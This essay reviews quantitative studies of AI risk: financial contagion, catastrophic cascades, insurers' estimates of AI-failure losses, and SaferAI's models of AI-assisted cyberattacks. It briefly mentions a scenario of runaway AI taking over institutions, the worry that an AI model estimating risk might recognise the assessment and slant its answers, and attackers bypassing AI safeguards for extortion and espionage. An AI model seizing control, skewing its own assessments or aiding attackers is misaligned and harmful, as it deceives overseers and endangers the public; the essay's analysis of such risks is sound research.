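Investors who use similar AI models may buy and sell the same things at the same time. Suppose ten funds each want to sell $10 million of a bond, and buyers will take $20 million a day without asking for a lower price. If one fund sells each day, the price holds. If all ten act on the same signal on the same day, they have to lower the price to sell the other $80 million. The lower price may then push other investors to sell.

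Speed makes this worse because people have less time to stop a mistake. Cecchetti and colleagues cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. They acknowledge that such crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon recovered and few institutions were affected. Similar behaviour among institutions is also not new. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies already supply more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. It is unclear how much AI adds to this, and some economists think it may instead make markets more efficient.

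The report's central table shows which features of AI contribute to each source of risk, in the authors' judgement. They support these links with arguments and precedents, not calculations or simulations. Difficulty in monitoring AI systems contributes to all five sources, while concentration among providers and similarity between models contribute to four each.

The executive summary, edited from a draft by Google's NotebookLM, lists the features "in order of importance". But according to the paper, the table does not measure intensity, and a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. The order therefore reflects only the number of ways each feature might cause trouble. A supervisor could use the list as a checklist, but would need other evidence to decide whether a shared AI provider deserves more attention than, say, banks' property loans.

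That evidence would have to show which institutions depend on which AI provider, how long they could work without it, and how they would trade if their AI models failed. With those facts, a modeller could add AI providers to a network of banks, much as cyber insurers try to trace their customers' cloud suppliers. Cecchetti and colleagues call for more analysis of how widely the financial sector uses AI.

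### From banks to societies

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to disasters that could kill 10% or more of humanity, a figure they use as a rough threshold. They argue that researchers have focused too much on hazards, such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and too little on how societies turn a hazard into a catastrophe.

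Their account has three other parts. Vulnerability is what makes a society suffer badly from a given hazard, much as B's thin cushion lets A's loss reach C. Amplification is the growth of the damage, as when bankruptcy costs destroy assets along the chain. Another example is the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk is risk that becomes active only if conditions change. For example, if a country cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly.

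Arnscheidt and colleagues believe that vulnerability has been growing because the world is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. They borrow a comparison with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Researchers found the same trade-off in highly diversified banking networks. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that AI could lead to catastrophe through economic disruption, or through interactions with biological and nuclear risks, well before any system matches human abilities in every area.

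They offer this as a way of organising research and say that it is not a complete causal model. It contains no probabilities or loss estimates, and they generated no new data. They think nobody knows all the possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is.

The framework could still change priorities. Suppose three hazards have expected annual losses of $10 billion, $8 billion and $6 billion. A government that worked down the list might spend its budget on halving the first, which would save $5 billion a year. If the same money could buy emergency food reserves that cut the losses from all three by a quarter, it would save $6 billion a year. A ranking of hazards would not include the reserves, because they aren't a response to any one hazard. But the comparison requires numbers for each hazard and for the reserves, which Arnscheidt and colleagues do not provide.

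### Undheim's disasters to 2075

Undheim (2024) quantifies cascades in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*. The paper, from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, projects 19 indicators to 2075. The indicators cover science and technology, government, the economy, social conditions, the environment and health, but most of the published results concern economic output and trade.

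Undheim starts with five scenarios: a boom that ends in collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, an escape of engineered organisms, and a world war. Each scenario changes the growth rates of the indicators, by 50% for a "high" impact and 30% for a "medium" one. In most cases growth slows without turning negative. The effects of a shock last about a decade, a figure Undheim bases on the Great Depression. The economy eventually recovers in most of the single-disaster scenarios, although after the world war it barely returns to its 2025 level by 2075.

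In Undheim's scenario of runaway AI on its own, AI systems and their human allies take over key institutions, yet economic output grows rapidly from 2050. Anyone who ranked the five disasters by lost output would put this one near the bottom or count it as a benefit.

When Undheim combines disasters, all the growth rates in the model turn negative, with "minimal rebound" until 2075. In the worst case, which the paper calls the "monster" scenario, Undheim also multiplies the downward effect by between 1.1 and 1.3. The model then produces a depression with no visible recovery within 25 years.

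To see which of these assumptions matters most, imagine an economy with an output of 100 that would normally grow by 3% a year. These figures are illustrative and are not Undheim's:

| What happens over the next 25 years | Output at the end |
|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 209 |
| Grows 1.5% a year | 145 |
| Shrinks 3% a year for ten years, then grows 3% a year | 115 |
| Shrinks 3% a year throughout | 47 |
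| Shrinks 3.9% a year throughout (3% × 1.3) | 37 |

The multiplier of 1.3 lowers the final output from 47 to 37. The assumption that the economy keeps shrinking has a much larger effect. If growth returned after ten years, as it does in Undheim's treatment of single disasters, output would end above where it started. The long depression therefore results mostly from Undheim's assumption and is not evidence that combined disasters would prevent a recovery.

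The number of disasters needed is just as sensitive to assumptions. When Undheim assumed that the damage from simultaneous disasters adds up, severe effects appeared only after five to seven disasters. When each disaster made the others worse, fewer were enough. The paper's abstract gives the number that would put the world on a path towards extinction as three to five, with a "modest interaction effect", while its conclusion gives it as "two or more". Undheim acknowledges that the results depended somewhat on "our assessment of the cascading weight of each risk dimension".

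"Extinction" is also a strong word for a model that tracks economic decline and does not estimate deaths. Undheim notes that even the monster scenario does not reach extinction.

The risk depends heavily on whether a cascade requires two disasters or five. Suppose each of five disasters has a 10% chance of striking in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance of at least two is about 8%, and the chance of all five is one in 100,000. But if a single cause had a 1% chance of setting off all five, the chance of all five would be about a thousand times higher, just as a shared cause can defeat several reactor safeguards at once. Undheim describes the scenarios as sets of if-then conditions and gives no probabilities, so a government cannot use them to decide whether to worry more about a cascade than about a single pandemic or war.

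## Insurers' estimates of losses from an AI failure

Insurers ask how much they would have to pay if one widely used AI model failed, which is a narrower question than Undheim's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market for AI models that businesses rent.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to the blog post *The coverage gap*. He was more worried about thousands of claims at once. If a faulty update led 10,000 companies to claim $1 million each, insurers would owe $10 billion.

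Cyber insurers already face this kind of accumulation with cloud companies. But customers notice a cloud outage within minutes, while a faulty AI model may go unnoticed, like the database in the Sybil scenario. Trout and colleagues point out that most firms building on these AI models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps in an outage, but much less when nobody has noticed that the answers are wrong.

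### CyberCube's six event families

In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out the cyber modelling firm CyberCube's framework for losses from an AI failure. The framework sorts these losses into six "event families" by what goes wrong.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example | Likely lines of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The way developers build or train an AI model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books | Media, technology errors and omissions |
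| 2. Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a A$440,000 report with invented citations | Professional liability, general liability |
| 3. Automated decision failure | AI makes a bad decision and acts on it | A refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented | Professional liability, directors and officers |
| 4. AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million award against Tesla after a fatal Autopilot crash | Product liability, motor, property |
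| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or trick it | A $25.6 million theft from the engineering firm Arup using deepfakes | Cyber, crime |
| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI model or service that customers rely on fails or disappears | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release | Cyber, technology errors and omissions |

The last column is inferred from the harms that Laux and colleagues describe. They leave insurers to decide what is covered, because policy wordings differ. They supply a grid of the six families against 11 types of policy, in which each insurer marks every combination as covered, excluded or unclear.

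The framework gives no frequency or loss distribution for any of its six families. It can therefore help an insurer find policies that might pay for an AI failure, but it cannot produce an exceedance curve. Most of its examples are losses at a single company. The main sources of accumulation are the sixth family and parts of the fifth, such as a self-spreading attack. To model these, an insurer would need to know how often a fault occurs, how many customers it reaches, and how long it lasts before someone finds it.

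Insurers also lack data on how their customers use AI. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. Suppose 1,000 of an insurer's customers use the same AI model, 900 to draft letters and 100 to approve payments. If a fault costs each customer using it for payments $2 million and the others nothing, the total loss is $200 million. An insurer that assumed all 1,000 used it for payments would estimate the loss at $2 billion.

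### Where the headline figures came from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is a July 2026 study from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes AIUC as a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. These agents are systems that can place orders, move money or change software with little or no human oversight. The study's 37 authors include one researcher each from Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the lead author, Trout, necessarily endorses every claim.

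According to one estimate, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Actuarial Review gives the example of a company officer who consults an AI model before making a decision that investors dislike. If the investors sue, the insurer may have to pay under a directors and officers policy that never mentions AI.

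Trout and colleagues took the 90% figure from a 2026 Aon fact sheet and don't explain whether it is a share of policies, of insurers' maximum possible payouts, or of their expected claims. They also cite a view that many insurers "don't know how exposed they are" because they have no data, which makes it hard to see how anyone measured the share. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) applies the figure to AI in general, although the study gives it only for agents.

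Even an accurate share would not show how much insurers could lose. Ninety per cent of $1 billion would be a minor problem for the industry, but 90% of $1 trillion could ruin it. The share would also fall to zero if insurers excluded AI from every ordinary policy, even though AI systems would fail just as often.

Trout and colleagues write that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. They assume the $100 billion and do not describe the disaster, model its damage or give it a probability. They base the larger figure on two cyber scenarios from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, the Sybil scenario and an attack on the American power grid, reasoning that an AI catastrophe might be similar. The Sybil totals depended on economic shocks that the Cambridge team designed, so the AI figure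 has the same weakness.

Trout and colleagues expect most of the damage from an AI failure to come from a loss of confidence, as insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI and investors sell their shares. Their precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which a lack of terrorism insurance grounded airlines and halted construction projects. But this precedent suggests a total much smaller than $3 trillion. Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property in the attacks at $56 billion and the full cost at about $150 billion, both in 2026 dollars, which is a ratio of 2.7. At that ratio, $100 billion in direct damage would cost about $270 billion in all, and a total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

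The ratio could be higher for AI. Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI-related companies account for roughly three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, and that government intervention limited the damage in 2001. They do not calculate how much either factor would change the ratio.

The study does show its working for a smaller figure, AIUC's estimate that poor insurance could leave the American economy about $200 billion smaller in ten years than good insurance would. The company starts from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI will raise output by 5.4%, which it values at $1.97 trillion. The IMF's estimate depends on a national "AI preparedness" score, which is 0.77 for the United States. AIUC uses a score of 0.71 for poor insurance and 0.79 for good insurance, and scales the gain in proportion:

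$1.97 trillion × (0.79 − 0.71) ÷ 0.77 = about $0.205 trillion

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but AIUC chose both scores. It attributes the change to regulation and ethics, which make up a quarter of the index. AIUC therefore assumes that insurance could change the score for that part by nearly a third of its full range.

AIUC also compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. From 2023 to 2025 its index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even a reliable count of separate incidents would be of little help in estimating how often one fault affects thousands of customers.

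Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have priced new technology well with little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated the rate of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues consider this the right order of magnitude, unlike the government's estimate of one in 20,000. The broadest count of melted cores gives a rate of about one in 2,200. If the insurers meant melted cores, their estimate was more than five times too high and the government's was about nine times too low. Nuclear insurers also employed engineers and inspected plants, and reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

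### Exclusions, limits and new policies

Insurers have been changing their contracts without waiting for better estimates. In January 2026 a unit of Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The coverage gap* describes two main versions, one that excludes claims for both bodily injury and advertising injury and another that still covers physical harm.

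AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of forms excluding AI claims.

These exclusions are weak evidence that the risk is large. An insurer may exclude a small risk because it cannot price it, or because customers will pay extra for separate cover.

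Some insurers now sell cover for AI-related losses. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. It would pay, for example, if a chatbot's faulty installation guide caused water damage. QBE has added cover for fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it follows the Act's governance rules. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $50 million, between a hundredth and a tenth of what the largest users will need.

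An insurer that limits the payout on each policy can sell cover without knowing how often catastrophes happen, though it still needs an estimate of their frequency to set the price. If it sells 100 policies with limits of $50 million each, it can lose at most $5 billion on them in a year.

Many insurers also exclude large failures at the AI developer, and Trout and colleagues recommend this for now. A company might then be covered if its own settings lead a chatbot to invent a discount, but not if the developer's faulty update makes thousands of chatbots do the same. In the second case, the developer's customers would bear the loss, which is the kind insurers fear most.

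Insurers may struggle to enforce this exclusion because, without detailed logs, they often cannot tell whether the developer or the customer caused an error. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says that pricing coverage for agents is also difficult, because they leave few records and may behave differently when given the same task.

Visavadia (2026) reported Aon's concern about failures at major technology providers in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, published on 13 November 2026. Aon supplied the 90% figure, and Kalinich and two of his colleagues co-wrote AIUC's study, so Aon's warning is not independent support for it.

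### Who benefits from the warnings?

Some people in the industry say the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Financial Times report. PYMNTS does not name them or give a rival estimate. Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's co-founder, responded that fear of legal liability had held back AI use at larger companies.

The critics are right about the commercial interests. AIUC sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard for AI agents, and its study recommends that insurers reward customers who meet such standards. Four of the study's authors work for AIUC, which the study discloses as a conflict of interest. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC's $15 million first funding round. Aon arranges insurance, and CyberCube sells risk analysis to insurers.

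The same is true of the reinsurance broker Lockton Re's earlier warning about gaps in AI cover. Lockton Re produced the report with Armilla, which specialises in selling AI insurance, according to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026).

In AIUC's own study, Trout and colleagues also acknowledge two facts that support the critics: no flaw common to all AI agents has yet caused a major loss, and researchers have only demonstrated attacks that exploit such a flaw. But a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that the risk is small, as is true of the rarest hurricanes.

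### Harms that nobody insures

Insured loss is what insurers owe under their contracts, and it can be a small part of the harm. After a nuclear accident in the United States, private insurers pay about the first $500 million, the industry shares roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Private insurers would pay no more for an accident that did $100 billion of damage than for one that did $1 billion. Trout and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes. They also cite estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of losses from cyberattacks.

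Ranking disasters by insured loss can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose a software failure costs $10 billion and insurers pay half, while an epidemic started with AI's help costs $1 trillion and insurers pay 0.1%. Insurers lose $5 billion from the failure and $1 billion from the epidemic. They have good reason to worry more about the failure, but a government that copied their ranking would put the epidemic second even though it costs a hundred times as much.

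Insured losses are an especially poor measure of deaths. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful-death cases against AI companies to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are rich and the victims were young. The same death would lead to a smaller claim against a poorer company, and to none if the family could not show who was responsible. Trout and colleagues also expect almost no private cover for disasters above about $50 billion, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or loss of control. An insurer's expected losses leave out any deaths its policies exclude, even though the exclusion does not prevent them.

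Damage to institutions may produce no insurance claims. If AI-generated evidence made courts less reliable, people could lose cases they should have won, but no policyholder would file a claim for the lost trust in the courts. Better claims data would not show this harm, so governments need other evidence, such as surveys of experts, to rank it against other AI risks.

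## AI-assisted cyberattacks: from test scores to annual damage

CyberCube's framework lists criminals' use of AI among its six families of loss but gives no frequency or cost for it. SaferAI, the research organisation that breaks cyberattacks into steps, has tried to estimate both with nine risk models released in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the models, which convert an AI model's scores on hacking tests into expected damage per year.

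*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure in six steps. The modeller chooses scenarios, splits each one into factors, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators of what an AI model can do, estimates the uplift at each level of ability, and combines the results. SaferAI designed the procedure for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but doesn't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

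### Choosing nine attacks

SaferAI defines an attack by who carries it out, against whom and how. It rates attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists (1) to the best-resourced state agencies (5). It reduced the possible combinations to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts.

| Attack | Attacker level | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Rises most |
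| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Rises |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Rises |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | 3 | Rises |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Rises |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Falls |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rises |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rises |
| Espionage against governments and defence firms | 5 | Falls |

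The team favoured attacks that had been common, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The seven rises are therefore not evidence that AI helps with seven ninths of all cyberattacks. The nine estimates don't add up to the total risk either. Jackson and colleagues point out that scenarios covering only part of the danger give a lower bound at best.

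### Small changes, multiplied

Each risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, the team uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 stages. The team includes a stage only if failing there would end the attack, so the result resembles an event tree with a single path to the harm.

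Take an invented attack with five stages, in which AI improves every factor a little:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of passing each stage | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| Chance of passing all five | 7.8% | 16.8% | 2.2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $78 million | $266 million | 3.4 |

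No single estimate rises by more than 20%, but the expected loss more than triples because the estimates are multiplied together. Errors in them also multiply. If the true chance of passing each stage with AI were 0.65 rather than 0.7, the estimated loss would be 45% too high.

SaferAI asks experts for the chance that an attacker passes each stage, given that the attacker has passed the one before. This avoids treating the stages as independent when skilled attackers tend to pass all of them. But an attacker may use the same method several times in one attack, and the expert has to combine all those uses into one probability. The risk model also counts each stage as either a success or a failure, although an attacker can get through one stage while leaving traces that make the next one harder.

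### From a puzzle to a probability

For its estimates of attacks without AI, the team drew on police and government figures, security companies and news reports, mostly from the previous two or three years. One expert reviewed each risk model. Like cyber insurers, the team had poor data, and attackers reveal little about failed attempts.

A bad baseline distorts the dollar figures more than the ratios. If there are really 50 attackers in the example and AI still adds 20%, both losses halve and the ratio stays at 3.4. But a government deciding which of two kinds of attack to prioritize needs the dollar figures, because tripling a $10 million risk matters less than a 10% rise in a $1 billion one.

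To measure AI ability, the team then considered more than 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check a sample.

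Experts then estimated how likely an attacker of a given level would be to get through a certain stage if he had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. For other factors, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the amount of damage. No data connect solving a task to any of these estimates, so the link is entirely a matter of judgement.

The estimators' judgement goes furthest beyond the test scores for phishing, which shows the largest rise even though neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can deceive people. They justified the rise by pointing out that AI already helps criminals research their targets and write personalised emails. That is a sensible reason to expect a rise, but it has little to do with the test scores.

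In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies them and repeats. A draw therefore never combines one expert's high number of attackers with another's low damage. This method also gives an outlier great influence over the average. If eight experts expect a loss of $1 billion and the ninth expects $100 billion, the average is $12 billion, far from any expert's estimate. The human estimates in SaferAI's study showed a somewhat similar pattern, with an average above the middle half of the distribution.

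The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Unlike an exceedance curve, it doesn't show how likely an exceptionally bad year is. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme events hard to estimate by intuition and suggest modelling them separately. This gap matters most for infrastructure. *Threat Modeling*, a list of reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe of catastrophic attacks on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so a baseline built from past attacks contains nothing of that size.

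### Nine people and one AI model

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Every expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, along with a range and a reason for each guess. They did this twice, with a discussion in between led by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

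For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A second round barely changed the answers, so the team used only one round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

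Because the three quantities are multiplied together, differences between the two groups' estimates compound. If the simulated experts' estimates were half the human experts' for all three, their total would be an eighth of the human total. If they were 70% lower, it would be about a thirty-seventh. Murray and colleagues report that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk can be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

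There is no record of actual losses to show which group's estimates were closer. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this may only be because one AI model played all five. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger they are meant to measure. A more capable AI model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Policymakers may also trust such estimates less than human ones, even if they are equally accurate.

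The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate one-third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between disagreement and width of range averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts whose estimates were far from the others' were hardly less certain.

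### Why risk fell in two scenarios

In the two scenarios where risk fell, the simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. That is possible, but it would be odd if AI made spies and ransomware gangs less dangerous, since a skilled attacker could stop using a tool that didn't help. The simulated experts also acknowledged that the most capable attackers would limit these problems.

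The second cause is an artefact. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI fits a curve whose average is:

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $30 million, which gives an average of $6.5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI makes the typical attack 10% worse, which raises the best guess to $2.2 million, but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $5 million. The average falls to $2.55 million, so the risk model's damage estimate drops by 61%.

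Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. The same problem lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed those drops. It may therefore have caused the two falls and also made the seven rises smaller.

### Dividing up the increase

To find out what drives the uplift, the team uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result among those who contributed to it. In a risk model that only multiplies, the rule is simple: each factor's share is the logarithm of its own ratio, divided by the sum of all the logarithms. (Where some factors fall, the team ignores minus signs when it adds up the total.)

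In the five-stage example, the higher chance of success accounts for about 63% of the increase. The extra attackers and the extra attempts account for about 15% each, and the extra damage for 8%.

No single factor dominated across SaferAI's nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, and the simulated experts explained that attackers would still lack infrastructure and would risk attracting the police. The paper's summary lists three attack stages where AI helps most and its main text lists five, but the pattern varied so much between scenarios that neither list is reliable.

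The team suggests that defenders could use these shares to decide where to concentrate their efforts. But a factor's share of the increase doesn't measure how much a safeguard would reduce losses. In the example, halving the number of attempts would halve the expected loss, although attempts account for only 15% of the increase. This would be true even if AI had not affected attempts at all. Defenders need to know how far each factor could be reduced and at what cost, and Shapley values don't provide that information.

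They are more useful for showing which AI abilities to watch. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with scores on BountyBench than on Cybench. The team suggests that BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informs, but the steeper rise may only reflect a wider range of difficulty in its chosen tasks. By contrast, the risk model is little help in choosing what to study next, because the team found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

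Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative judgements, including setting priorities. That is reasonable where the same error affects every scenario. However, the narrow ranges lowered the estimates for some scenarios much more than others, and a list that combined human estimates for one attack with simulated estimates for the rest could put that attack ten times too high.

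### Should experts estimate the total instead?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach in an exchange with SaferAI in 2026. He expected better results from showing cybersecurity experts an AI model, telling them everything known about it, and asking how much damage it would do in a year. He argued that reactor engineers learn a great deal by combining component failures, but that multiplying estimates of attackers, attempts and damage teaches much less and leaves out how people respond.

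Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. Losses quadruple if the higher profits lead criminals to make twice as many attempts, but stay the same if companies instead improve their defences enough to bring the chance back down. SaferAI's risk models assume that defences stay as they are and that the number of attempts doesn't depend on profit. An expert who estimates total losses can at least try to allow for both responses.

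SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. It cited a textbook on expert elicitation, which refers to studies from the 1980s and 1990s that supported splitting questions up. It added that a single total cannot show where the risk comes from, so it cannot help anyone choose a safeguard.

Roger thought the ease of getting experts to agree was a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides this. SaferAI answered that experts who estimate a total may be picturing different attacks, so their disagreement may reveal little about AI. It conceded that it had not compared the two methods and said it would like to use both.

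*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti (GovAI, July 2026), reports a survey about computer worms, which are malware that spreads by itself. Respondents estimated yearly damage with and without a widely available AI model that could help attackers build destructive worms. With the model, their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median probability of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage (about as much as NotPetya did) in 2026 roughly tripled.

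The second of these figures is a point on an exceedance curve, which SaferAI's risk models don't supply. But the sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most. This partly supports SaferAI's argument, because people can agree that a danger has grown and still not know what to do about it. Roger's method, though, seems at least as good for deciding which risk is largest, and it takes much less work.

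### The scores and the losses since 2025

SaferAI estimated risk at two levels of AI ability: "state of the art", meaning the best AI models in October 2025, and "saturated", a hypothetical level at which an AI model can solve every task. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55% and 60% that autumn. If scores had kept rising at their 2025 pace, AI models would have solved every Cybench task by about the summer of 2026. The saturated estimates therefore probably describe today's AI models better on this kind of task than the state-of-the-art estimates do. BountyBench was much further from saturation, with a best score of 12.5% in SaferAI's study.

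Benchmark scores can't distinguish an AI model that barely reaches the top of the scale from one that is far more dangerous. Roger made this point about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose scores he thought were a poor guide to its likely impact. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. It plans to add tests on simulated computer networks, records of how AI models behave, and reports of real incidents.

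Nobody appears to have compared the estimates with losses in 2026. SaferAI said in 2026 that it had not yet checked its risk models against incident data. That September, Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, still considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field.

Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses don't change, somebody should review the model. But even a large increase in one kind of attack can be hard to detect in total losses, because worldwide losses from cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year and published figures vary widely. If one kind of attack cost $2 billion a year and then tripled, it would add about 1% to a total of $400 billion. The databases that track software flaws also don't usually record whether AI played a part, and as more attackers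 use AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with.

The estimates also assume that every attacker uses AI and has bypassed its safeguards. In the five-stage example, losses rise to 3.4 times their original level if all attackers use AI, but only to 1.6 times if a quarter of them do. A small rise in real losses could therefore mean that the risk model was wrong or that criminals were slow to adopt AI.

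The assumptions about access and unchanged defences make SaferAI's estimates too high, while cautious simulated experts and missing scenarios make them too low. Readers cannot tell which errors are larger, and the reviewers of the 1975 reactor study had the same problem.

### Berkeley's network for risk thresholds

Some decisions, such as whether a company should release an AI model, need only a yes or a no. For such decisions, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) recommends that developers define the threshold for intolerable cyber risk as a probability, rather than by what an AI model can do. It proposes calculating this probability with a Bayesian network.

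SaferAI also draws its risk models as Bayesian networks, but they are close to simple chains. They give the chance that a whole attack succeeds, and they can't be used to reason from one stage to another. The Berkeley design includes defences as separate variables, so new evidence about either attacks or defences changes the estimate.

Here is an invented example with two variables. An AI model is either very good or ordinary at writing phishing emails, and companies either have or haven't updated their email filters. All four combinations are equally likely.

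| | Chance that phishing losses double within a year |
|---|---|
| Very good AI model, old filters | 40% |
| Very good AI model, updated filters | 10% |
| Ordinary AI model, either kind of filter | 2% |

The chance that losses double starts at 13.5%. If a test then shows that the AI model is very good, the chance rises to 25%. If companies are known to have updated their filters, it falls to 10%. A regulator with a 20% limit would have stopped the release after the test and allowed it after the update. A limit based on ability alone would have blocked the release with or without the update.

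Real incidents could also change the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The estimates in SaferAI's current risk models change only with benchmark scores, so neither case would affect them.

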